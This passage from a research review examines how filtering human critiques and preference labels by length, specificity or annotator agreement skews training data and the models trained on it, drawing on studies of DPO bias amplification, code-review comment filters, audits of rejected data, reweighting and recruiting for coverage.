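With three to five annotators per answer, as in HelpSteer3, most answers would therefore have no annotator from a small group unless the developer deliberately assigned one.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose age, sex, race and education were known. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the unfiltered ratings. The models did not differ significantly in predicting offensiveness ratings. The researchers suggest that views of offensiveness did not vary systematically between these groups.

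NUTMEG also needs data on who belongs to which group, and self-descriptions can be false. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by their answers, clustering those who tend to agree. Ivey and colleagues suggest that such clusters could replace demographic groups in their model, but they have not tested this. Spammers who always give the same answer agree with each other perfectly, so they could form their own cluster and be mistaken for a group with a distinct opinion.

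Neither approach helps a lone dissenter. NUTMEG assumes that attentive members of a group all give the same answer, so it treats any other answer as spam. If only one annotator in a group does the subtraction, her correct grade lowers her estimated competence.

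## Does the skew reach the trained model?

Filtering corrections or objections out of a dataset matters for a chatbot only if it changes what models trained on that dataset learn. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training one model on the critiques that a length, specificity or effort filter keeps and another on the ones it drops. The existing evidence covers separate steps between the dataset and the model's behaviour, and most of it comes from preference labels and programmers' comments on code.

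### The path from missing critiques to behaviour

Training raises the probability that a critic model gives to the human critique of each answer, so the model learns which faults people mention as well as how they phrase them. If a fifty-word minimum has removed most corrections like "90 minus 56 is 34", the critic is trained on wrong sums followed by remarks about tone, and it learns to write such remarks itself.

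A reward model learns which answers are preferred by the people left after filtering, and a chatbot trained on its scores learns to produce those answers. Some filters select people directly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from real chats but leaves out non-English prompts, users with fewer than three conversations, and users whose feedback a model does not classify as meaningful. What occasional users want therefore has no influence on the trained model, even if it differs from what regular users want.

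Neither step is certain. Earlier training may have taught a model to treat a wrong sum as more serious than a cold tone, and a small change in the mix of critiques may have no visible effect.

### Whose comments a critic imitates

In code review, programmers comment on changes that their colleagues propose. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 comments by reviewers with almost no experience of a project with 88 by very experienced ones. The experienced reviewers gave reasons more often, by 34 percentage points, and wrote more about faults that break a program, while the inexperienced ones wrote more about names and layout.

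The researchers then trained models to write such comments, giving more weight to human comments written by more experienced people. They measured experience in twelve ways, trained a model for each, and read 100 comments from every model without knowing which model had written them. An ordinary model raised 7 faults that could break a program, and the twelve others each raised between 8 and 16. Comments about layout fell from 6 to between 3 and 5. The model that raised 16 serious faults raised fewer maintenance and readability problems than the ordinary one (19 compared with 24).

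This is fairly direct evidence that a critic's choice of faults depends on whose comments it learns from. The numbers are small, though, and only the highest of the twelve results for serious faults differed significantly from the ordinary model's 7. Lin and colleagues also weighted comments instead of dropping them. A filter is the extreme case of weighting, in which every weight is one or zero.

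### Preference training and shared biases

Researchers can add a bias of known size to preference labels and see how much of it a model learns. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Every answer ended with a first name that suggested a gender (woman or man) and a race (Black or White). Sixty simulated annotators then compared the answers on quality, but on average they also favoured women's names and Black names. Between two equally good answers, a typical annotator would choose the one with the favoured name 73% of the time.

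The same paper reports tests on the judgments of 227 real annotators in MultiPref. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, also beat answers without it about 73% of the time. The table shows two models, with half a billion and eight billion parameters, before and after DPO.

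| | Small model before | Small model after | Larger model before | Larger model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with a woman's name | 49.8% | 96.4% | 46.5% | 96.7% |
| Signs with a Black name | 51.7% | 99.1% | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 289 | 385 | 310 | 378 |
| Uses Markdown (adjusted for length) | 58.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 56.7% |

Answers became a third longer in the small model and 22% longer in the larger one. Some of this may be an improvement, since a longer answer is sometimes better. But the starting models had already trained on the answers most annotators chose, so they may already have been wordier than usual.

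The models had learned the annotators' taste in formatting, but counting headings in their output would not have shown this, because the change in formatting was smaller than the variation between training runs. A model trained with DPO implicitly scores answers, and these scores predicted annotators' choices about 7 percentage points better for pairs that differed in formatting than for other pairs.

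The planted biases grew so much because of how DPO and similar methods turn votes into behaviour:

1. Suppose two answers are equally good and only one has a certain attribute. An annotator with a bias of size θ picks that one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). If θ is 0.3, she picks it 57% of the time.
2. Ordinary preference training has no separate place for bias, so it treats the lean as a real difference in quality of 0.3.
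3. The best model by the method's own standard multiplies the original odds of an answer by e^(quality ÷ β), where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds of the attribute rise by a factor of e³, or about 20.

If 57% of votes favored the attribute, a model that began by using it half the time would end up using it 95% of the time. Real training can stop short of this optimum, but the model would still shift in the same direction.

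To apply the calculation to a filter, suppose that among otherwise equal answers, 48% of votes favour a warm tone, and that removing some annotators raises this to 52%. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that uses the warm tone half the time, this four-point change would raise the ideal model's use of the tone from 31% to 69%. Ferrara and colleagues did not filter annotators, so their experiments are evidence that models learn a taste that annotators share, but not that filters create one.

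Keeping dissenting annotators in the data did not prevent the skew. A third of the simulated annotators tended to vote against Black names, but the models still signed with Black names about 99% of the time because training followed the average vote.

Votes also can't show whether a shared taste is a bias. If every annotator's bias towards long answers rose and the true value of length fell by the same amount, every vote would be just as likely as before. Only the differences between annotators show up in the data, and an agreement filter removes some of those. The paper's remedy adds a number for each annotator's bias towards an attribute that the developer names in advance. It removed 81 to 95% of the planted shift and about half of the lengthening. It doesn't correct for attributes that nobody names, and correcting one attribute can shift the pressure to another. An older correction for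 length, used at its published strength, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised its use of Markdown to 70%.

### People whose judgments models predict badly

Some models are designed to predict how each individual will judge a text instead of learning one average taste. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such methods on 46 English datasets of ratings. They hid some of the ratings, had each method predict them, and compared the errors for each annotator with how often that annotator disagreed with others who rated the same texts.

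The methods did worse for people who disagreed more. Within a dataset, each additional standard deviation of disagreement went with an increase in squared error equal to 2.5% of the scale's squared range (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3%). On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an extra 250 in mean squared error. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of methods. The number of texts a person had rated made no clear difference.

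Lowmanstone and colleagues point out that the study is correlational. These methods rely partly on other people's ratings, so anyone whose ratings are unusual is harder to predict, including a spammer who answers at random. The researchers relied on the datasets' makers to ensure that the ratings were sincere, and did not test what happens when someone's data is removed. The result still suggests that a model can serve people with unusual opinions badly even when it was trained on their judgments and designed to represent them individually.

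### An analogy from pretraining

Before a language model learns from human feedback, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers filter this text too, but this is only an analogy for filtering critiques, because web pages are not judgments of answers and there are far more of them. Deas and colleagues measured the loss of African American Language, and Lucy and colleagues measured the loss of fashion pages, but these measurements don't show how a model trained on the filtered text would behave.

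*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered web text. One of the filters was Gopher's repetition rule, which Lucy and colleagues had also applied. A model with a billion parameters did best when trained on unfiltered text, but only after long training. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, and the researchers saw no sign that more training would change this. Whether "low-quality" text is worth keeping can therefore depend on the model as much as on the text. If the same is true of critiques, a filter that helps a small critic could hurt a large one. However, the study measured how well models predict text, not whose opinions or style they reproduce.

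### The gains from filtering feedback

Some experiments have trained models on both filtered and unfiltered feedback, and several found that filtering helped. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) came closest to testing a specificity filter in *Too Noisy To Learn*. They used a language model to label 117,739 code review comments as "valid" if they requested a clear change to the code and "noisy" if they didn't. For example, "Why do we have this flag?" is a noisy comment.

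The team trained models to write review comments using the full set, the comments that each of two filtering models had kept, or random samples of the same size. They scored the results with BLEU-4, which measures overlap in wording with what the human reviewer wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100. They left the test set unfiltered, and labelled part of it by hand. These are the results for one of the two models they trained:

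| Training comments | Number | All test comments | Valid ones | Noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.41 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.02 |
| Random sample | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.43 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 5.18 |
| Random sample | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 5.66 |

Training on the third of the comments that the filter chose produced a better model than training on all of them. The random samples show that the smaller dataset alone did not cause the improvement. When the researchers rated 100 comments generated by each model, average informativeness rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5 with the GPT-3.5 filter.

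The results also show a skew reaching one model, whose comments resembled the kept kind more and the removed kind less after filtering. The second model's comments resembled both kinds more, so the decline in resemblance to the removed kind may not be general. The ratings favour the filter somewhat, because a comment scored highly for informativeness if it gave a concrete suggestion, which is close to the filter's definition of a valid comment. The researchers did not rate whether the comments were correct.

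GPT-3.5 achieved this while rejecting most of the valid comments. In a sample of 270 comments that the team had labelled, it rejected 109 of the 172 valid ones. Of the 74 comments it kept, 63 were valid. Llama 3 kept about 85% of the valid comments, and its filter still produced roughly three quarters of the gain on the full test set.

In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such a filter is supposed to remove. They judged 184 of 383 comments from the same dataset unsuitable for training. The largest groups were 56 questions that suggested no change and 44 comments that nobody could have inferred from the lines of code shown. They regard many of these as a legitimate part of reviewing. Reviewers also phrase suggestions as questions out of politeness, as Lin and colleagues note, so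 it can be hard to tell a question from a criticism. There is still a strong case for dropping comments that depend on unseen code, since a model trained on them would learn to guess. Centellas-Claros and colleagues would prefer to show the model more of the code.

They also tried sorting the comments with language models. On their own 383 comments, GPT-4o-mini rejected 59% to 88% of the suitable ones, depending on the instructions. GPT-3.5 did better but still rejected at least 39%. Both models are old, and current ones may be more accurate.

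Outside code review, the gains are less consistent. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support system that learns from annotations by support staff. Filtering removed 14.3% of the examples used to train its search component and 34.5% of those used to train the part that writes answers. The share of relevant documents that search found rose by 3.8 percentage points and citations improved by 1.9 points, but the helpfulness and correctness of the answers did not change measurably. The discarded third of the answer-writing examples may have been no use for improving helpfulness or correctness, or losing them may have offset the benefit of cleaner data.

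*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that evaluates other models' answers, tested filtering with a reward model on four large datasets. The effect varied between datasets, so the developers decided whether to filter each one after trial training runs. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compared methods for cleaning preference labels and also found that how well they worked depended on the dataset, the model and the training method.

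### When the test has passed the same filter

A measured gain can mislead if the developer filters the test data the same way as the training data. Suppose 40% of all critiques correct errors and 60% comment on style, and a length filter changes the shares to 10% and 90%. One critic trains on all the critiques and another on the filtered set. The table gives invented figures for how often each critic makes the same point as a human critique.

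| | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections matched | 50% | 20% |
| Style comments matched | 50% | 60% |
| Score on a filtered test | 50% | 56% |
| Score on an unfiltered test | 50% | 44% |

On the filtered test, filtering seems to help by six points. On the critiques people actually wrote, it hurts by six.

Rewriting feedback can have a similar effect. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) compared a model trained on original review comments with one trained on versions that a language model had rewritten. Each model was apparently tested on the same kind of comments it was trained on, and the second model's wording overlapped more with its test comments. The rewritten comments may be better training data, or they may just be more uniform and so easier to predict.

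Testing on a second, independent benchmark reduces this risk. *WritingBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing, used its scoring method to cut 24,000 training answers to 12,000. Models trained on the selected half did better than models trained on everything, both on WritingBench, as expected, and on another team's benchmark. If both benchmarks rely on model judges that favour similar answers, the second is less independent than it looks. Model judges also often fail to recognise a corrected answer.

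In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) report figures that show both the benefit of a filter and the circularity. Their data is for testing evaluator models, not for training. They generated pairs of conversations between a customer and an AI agent, instructing the agent to behave better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier. They labeled the conversation with the better instructions as the better one. Two judge models then compared each pair without seeing the label, and the pair was kept only if both chose the conversation labeled better. Three people also compared the conversations in each of 150 pairs, including pairs that the judges had rejected.

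| | Before filtering | After the first judge | After both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 150 | 114 | 104 |
| Labels that match the human majority | 73.3% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Agreement between label and human majority | 0.468 | 0.686 | 0.694 |
| Agreement among the people | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.383 |

The last two rows use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The labels became clearly more accurate. The people who checked them had no part in the filtering, so this gain was not built into the procedure, as HelpSteer2's rise in agreement was. Their agreement with each other and their average confidence barely changed, so the filter had not simply kept the easy cases. It removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels and 22 of the 110 right ones. The second judge contributed little, since people supported the labels of eight of the ten pairs it rejected.

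The same figures show that a filtered test can overstate the accuracy of a model that resembles the filter. The first judge agrees with every label in the surviving pairs because it rejected every pair where it disagreed. Across all 150 pairs, it agrees with the human majority on 118, or 79%. Chang and colleagues had the evaluators they tested score each conversation separately, so a judge from the filter would not automatically get a perfect score. They still flagged the three of the 25 evaluators that had also helped generate or filter the data.

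## Which ways of selecting feedback lose less, and what do they cost?

Chang and colleagues knew that their filter had removed 22 correct labels only because they also had people compare the pairs it rejected. A similar check on rejected critiques is the cheapest of six ways to reduce such losses. The other five, in rough order of increasing cost, are setting separate cut-offs for each subject or language, weighting the surviving critiques, asking people for more detail, keeping the critiques that lead to better answers, and recruiting a wider range of annotators. No published study appears to have compared these methods on the same human critiques, so the evidence comes from related fields or from critiques written by models.

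### Auditing the rejects

Lawyers have long faced this problem, because each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents and usually has too many to read. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) call the documents that a keyword search leaves out the "null set", and the share of all relevant documents that a search finds its "recall". They cite a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, checking only those would not have shown that most of the relevant documents were missing. A developer who reads only the critiques that passed a filter can be misled in the same way.

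The lawyers' remedy is an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the null set and counts the relevant documents. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from a law firm, describes a court ruling that such a test was reasonable and proportional. For critiques, the procedure could be:

1. Store every rejected critique, along with the rule that rejected it.
2. Draw random samples of rejected and kept critiques and mix them together.
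3. Have experts judge whether each critique reports a real fault, without telling them which sample it came from.
4. Publish the results, together with retention rates by annotator group, language and type of error.

Suppose the experts find 40 useful critiques among 200 rejects, or 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200), about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%. If the filter rejected 10,000 critiques, it threw away between about 1,450 and 2,550 useful ones. Reviewing the 200 rejects at ten minutes each would take an expert about 33 hours. The estimate is precise enough to show whether a filter has a serious problem, but not to compare small groups. If 25 of the 200 rejects are in one language and 5 of those are useful, the interval for that language runs from about 9% to 39%.

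The share of rejected critiques that are useful also means little without the number rejected. Suppose two filters are each applied to a different set of 40,000 critiques, and with both, 80% of the kept critiques and 20% of the rejected ones are useful. The first filter rejects 10,000 critiques, so it keeps 24,000 of the 26,000 useful ones (92%). The second rejects 30,000 and keeps only 8,000 of 14,000 (57%). This is one reason to sample both kept and rejected critiques. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic discovery, warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall.

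*RARE* (2026) is a good example of auditing both what a filter accepts and what it rejects. It used a language model to filter material for a test of search systems in two stages, and eight researchers then judged 480 items, half of which had passed. Of the 120 rejected items judged at each stage, 51 were sound at the first and 59 at the second. Only 8 and 12 of the accepted items were flawed, so an audit of those alone would have made the filter look excellent. *RARE* accepted the losses because a faulty question harms a test more than a missing one. It's less clear that this trade-off suits training data, where the missing critiques may be the only ones of their kind.

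*ATCCaps* (2026), a dataset of air traffic control recordings, shows that an audit can take little work. It reports the retention rate for each month of recordings (2.23% to 6.68%) and an inspection of 25 removed samples per rejection rule. A sample that small can expose a badly broken rule, but even if all 25 removals looked reasonable, up to about 12% of the rule's removals could still be mistakes. Retention rates also depend on how strict the filter is, so Lucy and colleagues examined which web pages their quality filters favoured under two settings, one that removed the lowest-scoring 10% and one that kept only the top 10%.

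An audit can go wrong if its labels depend on the same measurement as the filter. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied software that finds construction workers in photographs, estimates their joint positions, and drops anyone whose joints it can't place confidently. They suspected that it dropped too many people who were kneeling or bending. They first sorted the rejected people by pose, using the same uncertain joint estimates. But when they added similar errors to reliable estimates, about as many ordinary poses were labeled as kneeling or bending, so the check could not confirm their suspicion. They then identified poses in four other ways, such as by the shape of the box around each person. On these measures, kneeling and bending workers passed the filter at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of everyone else, although nobody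 had checked the four measures by hand on the rejected images. An audit of critiques would have the same problem if one model both rejected vague comments and sorted the rejects by type of error, since it could misjudge a terse comment at both steps.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest judging an image separately for each use. A photograph in which the positions of a person's joints are uncertain can still help train a detector to recognize people. Similarly, the comment "Wrong" can't train a critic model to explain an error, but it can label the tablet answer as containing one. The researchers have not yet tested whether judging each use separately improves a trained model.

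### Separate cut-offs for each subject or language

A comment of 350 characters is short for a critique of code and fairly long for a critique of a simple answer in Korean. A developer can allow for this by setting a cut-off within each part of a dataset. The hypothetical 350-character rule kept 69.4% of HelpSteer3's critiques overall. To keep that share of every part, assuming lengths follow a normal curve, each cut-off has to be 0.51 standard deviations below the part's own mean:

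| Part of HelpSteer3 | Kept by a single cut-off of 350 | Cut-off that keeps 69.4% |
|---|---|---|
| General | 72.5% | 363 characters |
| Science and engineering | 73.7% | 369 characters |
| Coding | 81.2% | 422 characters |
| Multilingual | 46.1% | 283 characters |

The four parts then keep their original shares of the dataset, and the only extra cost is a little arithmetic.

The best evidence for separate thresholds comes from web text. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tested how confident a language classifier should be before they accepted a page as, say, Swahili. They trained models in nine languages on data selected with different thresholds. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili did best at about 0.3. They then set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

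Their results don't support making it a goal to keep the same share of every group's data. Even the low threshold for Swahili removed almost 65% of the Swahili data, and the researchers chose it because the resulting model performed well. *propella-1* (2026) similarly recommends separate thresholds after finding that the quality of web text differed across six European languages. If one group's critiques really are worse, keeping the same share from every group will let in more bad critiques. A developer therefore needs to audit each group's critiques to set its threshold well.

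It can also be unclear what a group's cut-off corrects for. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that multilingual annotators were more likely than others to call one answer only "slightly better" than the other. They suspect the vendors caused this, because one company supplied the multilingual annotators and another supplied everyone else, and the second may have trained people to give stronger judgments. Vendor differences could also explain part of the difference in critique length. If so, a cut-off for multilingual critiques would partly correct for one vendor's habits, and would need changing if the developer switched vendors.

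Filters that score annotators can make a similar allowance by comparing people with their own group, as NUTMEG does, or can limit the damage by removing under 5% of annotators. None of these measures helps someone whose critique is short compared with others from her own group. The exact correction of the tablet answer is 26 characters long and fails all four cut-offs in the table.

### Weighting the survivors

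A developer who has already filtered a dataset but knows each group's retention rate can weight each surviving critique by one divided by its group's retention rate. After the 350-character cut-off, the weight is 1 ÷ 0.461, or about 2.2, for multilingual critiques and 1 ÷ 0.812, or about 1.2, for coding critiques.

Out of every 1,000 critiques in HelpSteer3, about 198 are multilingual and 225 concern code. The cut-off keeps 91 of the multilingual critiques and 183 of the code critiques. Multiplying these counts by the unrounded weights restores both groups to their original totals and shares.

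Weighting does not, however, restore the 107 multilingual critiques that the filter removed, all of which were short. Multilingual critiques averaged 339 characters before filtering and about 434 after, and weighting the remaining ones equally leaves that average unchanged. If a fifth of the multilingual critiques were brief corrections below the cut-off, their share would still be zero after weighting.

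One way around this is to keep a random tenth of the short critiques and give each a weight of ten. Every kind of critique then has some chance of being kept, but the unequal weights make estimates less precise. Of 1,980 multilingual critiques, the cut-off keeps about 910, and the random tenth adds 107. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is about 340. These 1,017 critiques would therefore give estimates only about as precise as 340 equally weighted ones. Any spam among the 107 would also count ten times.

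Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a related kind of weighting on labels for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated a population in which half the people were quick to see a tweet as offensive and half were slow to. One dataset had six labels per tweet from the slow group and only three from the quick group. The method works as follows:

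1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators. This gives 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for the slow group and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for the quick one.
2. Multiply both by the same number so that they become whole numbers, here 1 and 2.
3. Copy each label until it appears that many times. Each label from the quick group therefore appears twice.

A model trained on the unbalanced labels underestimated how many people would find a tweet offensive. After the copying, its estimates were about as good as those of a model trained on a balanced sample. Its accuracy at simply classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the results were unstable and the method did not clearly help, except on tweets that divided people fairly evenly.

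The simulation favoured the method because only group membership made annotators differ. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to people's judgments. It also requires reliable population figures and honest answers from annotators about themselves. Critiques pose a further problem because a copied critique repeats one person's wording as well as her opinion, and a model may learn the wording.

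### Asking for more detail

When an annotator writes only "Wrong.", a project can ask her which part is wrong instead of discarding the critique. She might reply "90 minus 56 is 34", which makes the critique specific enough to use. Asking takes more of people's time than the previous methods do.

Survey researchers have tested simpler ways to get fuller answers. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, ran experiments in three surveys of students at Washington State University. Doubling the size of the answer box did not change the length of answers from students who replied early. Students who replied late wrote 3 to 7 more words with the larger box, and in two of four comparisons they raised more separate points. A note that answers could exceed the box added 6 to 19 words in both groups.

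They also told students that a question was very important and asked them to take their time. Answers to all three questions tested grew by 3 to 15 words. In one survey, students were mostly no more likely to raise new points, but on one of its two questions many more elaborated on the points they raised. However, the share who skipped these questions rose by four to six percentage points. In a later survey, the same two requests reduced skipping among early responders by six points, so the effect on skipping is hard to predict. University students may also respond better to written instructions than other people do.

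The introductions added between 14 and 34 seconds per answer. The Community Alignment project paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates, 30 extra seconds per critique would cost 23 to 75 cents, or $2,300 to $7,500 for 10,000 critiques. Asking only the people whose comments would otherwise be rejected would cost less.

Sharma and colleagues studied why chatbot users give so little feedback. They interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. Several said they could see something was wrong but couldn't explain it. Others found it quicker to fix the answer themselves, or had given up because the chatbot kept repeating the same mistake. Most of the five less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. A short comment may therefore come from someone who noticed a real fault but had trouble describing it or doubted that describing it would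 help.

The researchers then built a version of a chatbot with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, as they might in a shared document. They could also open a side panel where the model asked questions to help them turn a vague complaint into an instruction. Another tool suggested improvements to a comment before the user sent it. Twenty people completed one writing task with these tools and another with ordinary ChatGPT:

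| Feedback | ChatGPT | With the added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length (characters) | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could be due to chance, but the other three differences are too large for that. Participants still typed remarks such as "Need one more version". Some of the extra length may be quoted text, since the system sent highlighted passages to the model along with the comments. Participants used all the tools together, so the study can't show which tools helped.

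Giving better feedback was also more work. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of providing the right feedback was still on them, and they rated the finished texts and their own productivity about the same with either system. Paid annotators might accept the extra effort more readily than chatbot users, who can leave. Using a model to generate the follow-up questions is also risky, because if it doesn't detect a fault, its questions may steer the writer towards something else.

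A follow-up question should also depend on what a critique lacks, not on its length, or it will only produce padding.

### Keeping critiques that lead to better answers

A developer can also ignore a critique's length and wording and test whether a model that reads it produces a better answer.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, used such a test to select GPT-4o's critiques of solutions to maths problems. A model based on Llama3-8B received the problem, the faulty solution and the critique, and revised the solution ten times. The researchers kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions (at least four of the ten) reached the right answer. This left 76,321 critiques. Crowd workers checked random samples of these and found 1.2% to be of low quality, but this figure doesn't cover the critiques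 that failed the test.

Xi and colleagues considered a looser rule that would keep a critique if even one revision was right. They preferred the stricter one partly because a model sometimes ignores a bad critique and solves the problem from its own knowledge. The following invented cases show what each rule does:

| Critique | Chance that a revision is right | Kept if at least 4 of 10 are right | Kept if at least 1 of 10 is right |
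|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, about a fault the model can often fix alone | 50% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Correct, about a fault the model finds hard | 20% | 12% | 89% |
| Useless, about a fault the model finds hard | 5% | 0.1% | 40% |

The stricter rule removes useless critiques of hard faults, but it keeps most of the useless critiques of easy faults. It also drops most of the correct critiques of hard faults, even though these raise the model's chance of success from 5% to 20%. It therefore favours critiques of faults that the revising model can already fix. The researchers' own data may have hidden this problem, because they made many of the faulty solutions by inserting an error into a correct solution from the same kind of model.

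A fairer test would compare revisions made with the critique to revisions made without it, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did for user remarks. The useless critique in the first row would score zero, and the correct one in the second row 15 points. But ten revisions of each kind are too few, because the standard error of the difference is about 14 points. With a hundred of each, the error falls to about 5 points, but testing 10,000 critiques would take two million revisions instead of 100,000.

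Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, relied less on a single reviser. They started with pairs of critiques of the same answer, where GPT-4 had judged one critique better than the other. Four small models each revised the answer eight times using each critique, which gave 32 revisions per critique. A reward model scored the revisions, except in maths, where the researchers checked the final answers. They kept a pair only if the critique that GPT-4 preferred also led to better revisions on average.

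Comparing two critiques of the same answer largely removes the advantage of easy faults, since both critiques benefit from them equally. But if none of the four models can use a correct critique, the comparison still won't show its value. Outside maths, the result also depends on how the reward model scores answers, and automatic judges often rate a polished answer above a corrected one.

Models wrote the critiques in both studies, so we don't know how well either test would work on brief or oddly phrased human comments. Neither test suits the value objection. A revision that tells the daughter to ask her father about the tablets is better only for someone who shares the objection, so counting right answers can't establish whether it is an improvement.

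### Recruiting for coverage and keeping every judgment

All of these methods select feedback from people a project has already hired. If none of those people objects to secretly counting a grown man's pills, no selection rule can recover that objection. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend planning a preference dataset like a survey. Developers would define whose views they want, then recruit a set number of people from each group. They would also release each annotator's judgments instead of an average or a majority vote. The researchers acknowledge that this costs more.

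Community Alignment is the largest example so far. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The dataset contains individual judgments, and half of the annotators took part in at least 26 conversations, so researchers can study one person's preferences across many subjects. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how opinion divides on a single question, though even ten randomly chosen people can miss a small minority. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

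The developers found that the answers offered matter as well as the people choosing between them. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, people differed widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and answers that stressed security or self-expression. The answers that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41% of those preferences. When the developers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in 15% of cases. When they asked the model for four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. An annotator who must pick from four similar answers can't record a preference for something else, though she can say in a written critique what is missing.

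Community Alignment still used filters. Annotators went through a training phase and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. These checks could still have excluded people who failed for the reasons found in survey research, such as fast reading or a confusing layout. Releasing individual judgments also carries a privacy risk, since details of a person's background could help identify them. But releasing them lets other researchers apply an agreement filter and count what it removes, which they can't do if a developer publishes only the average.
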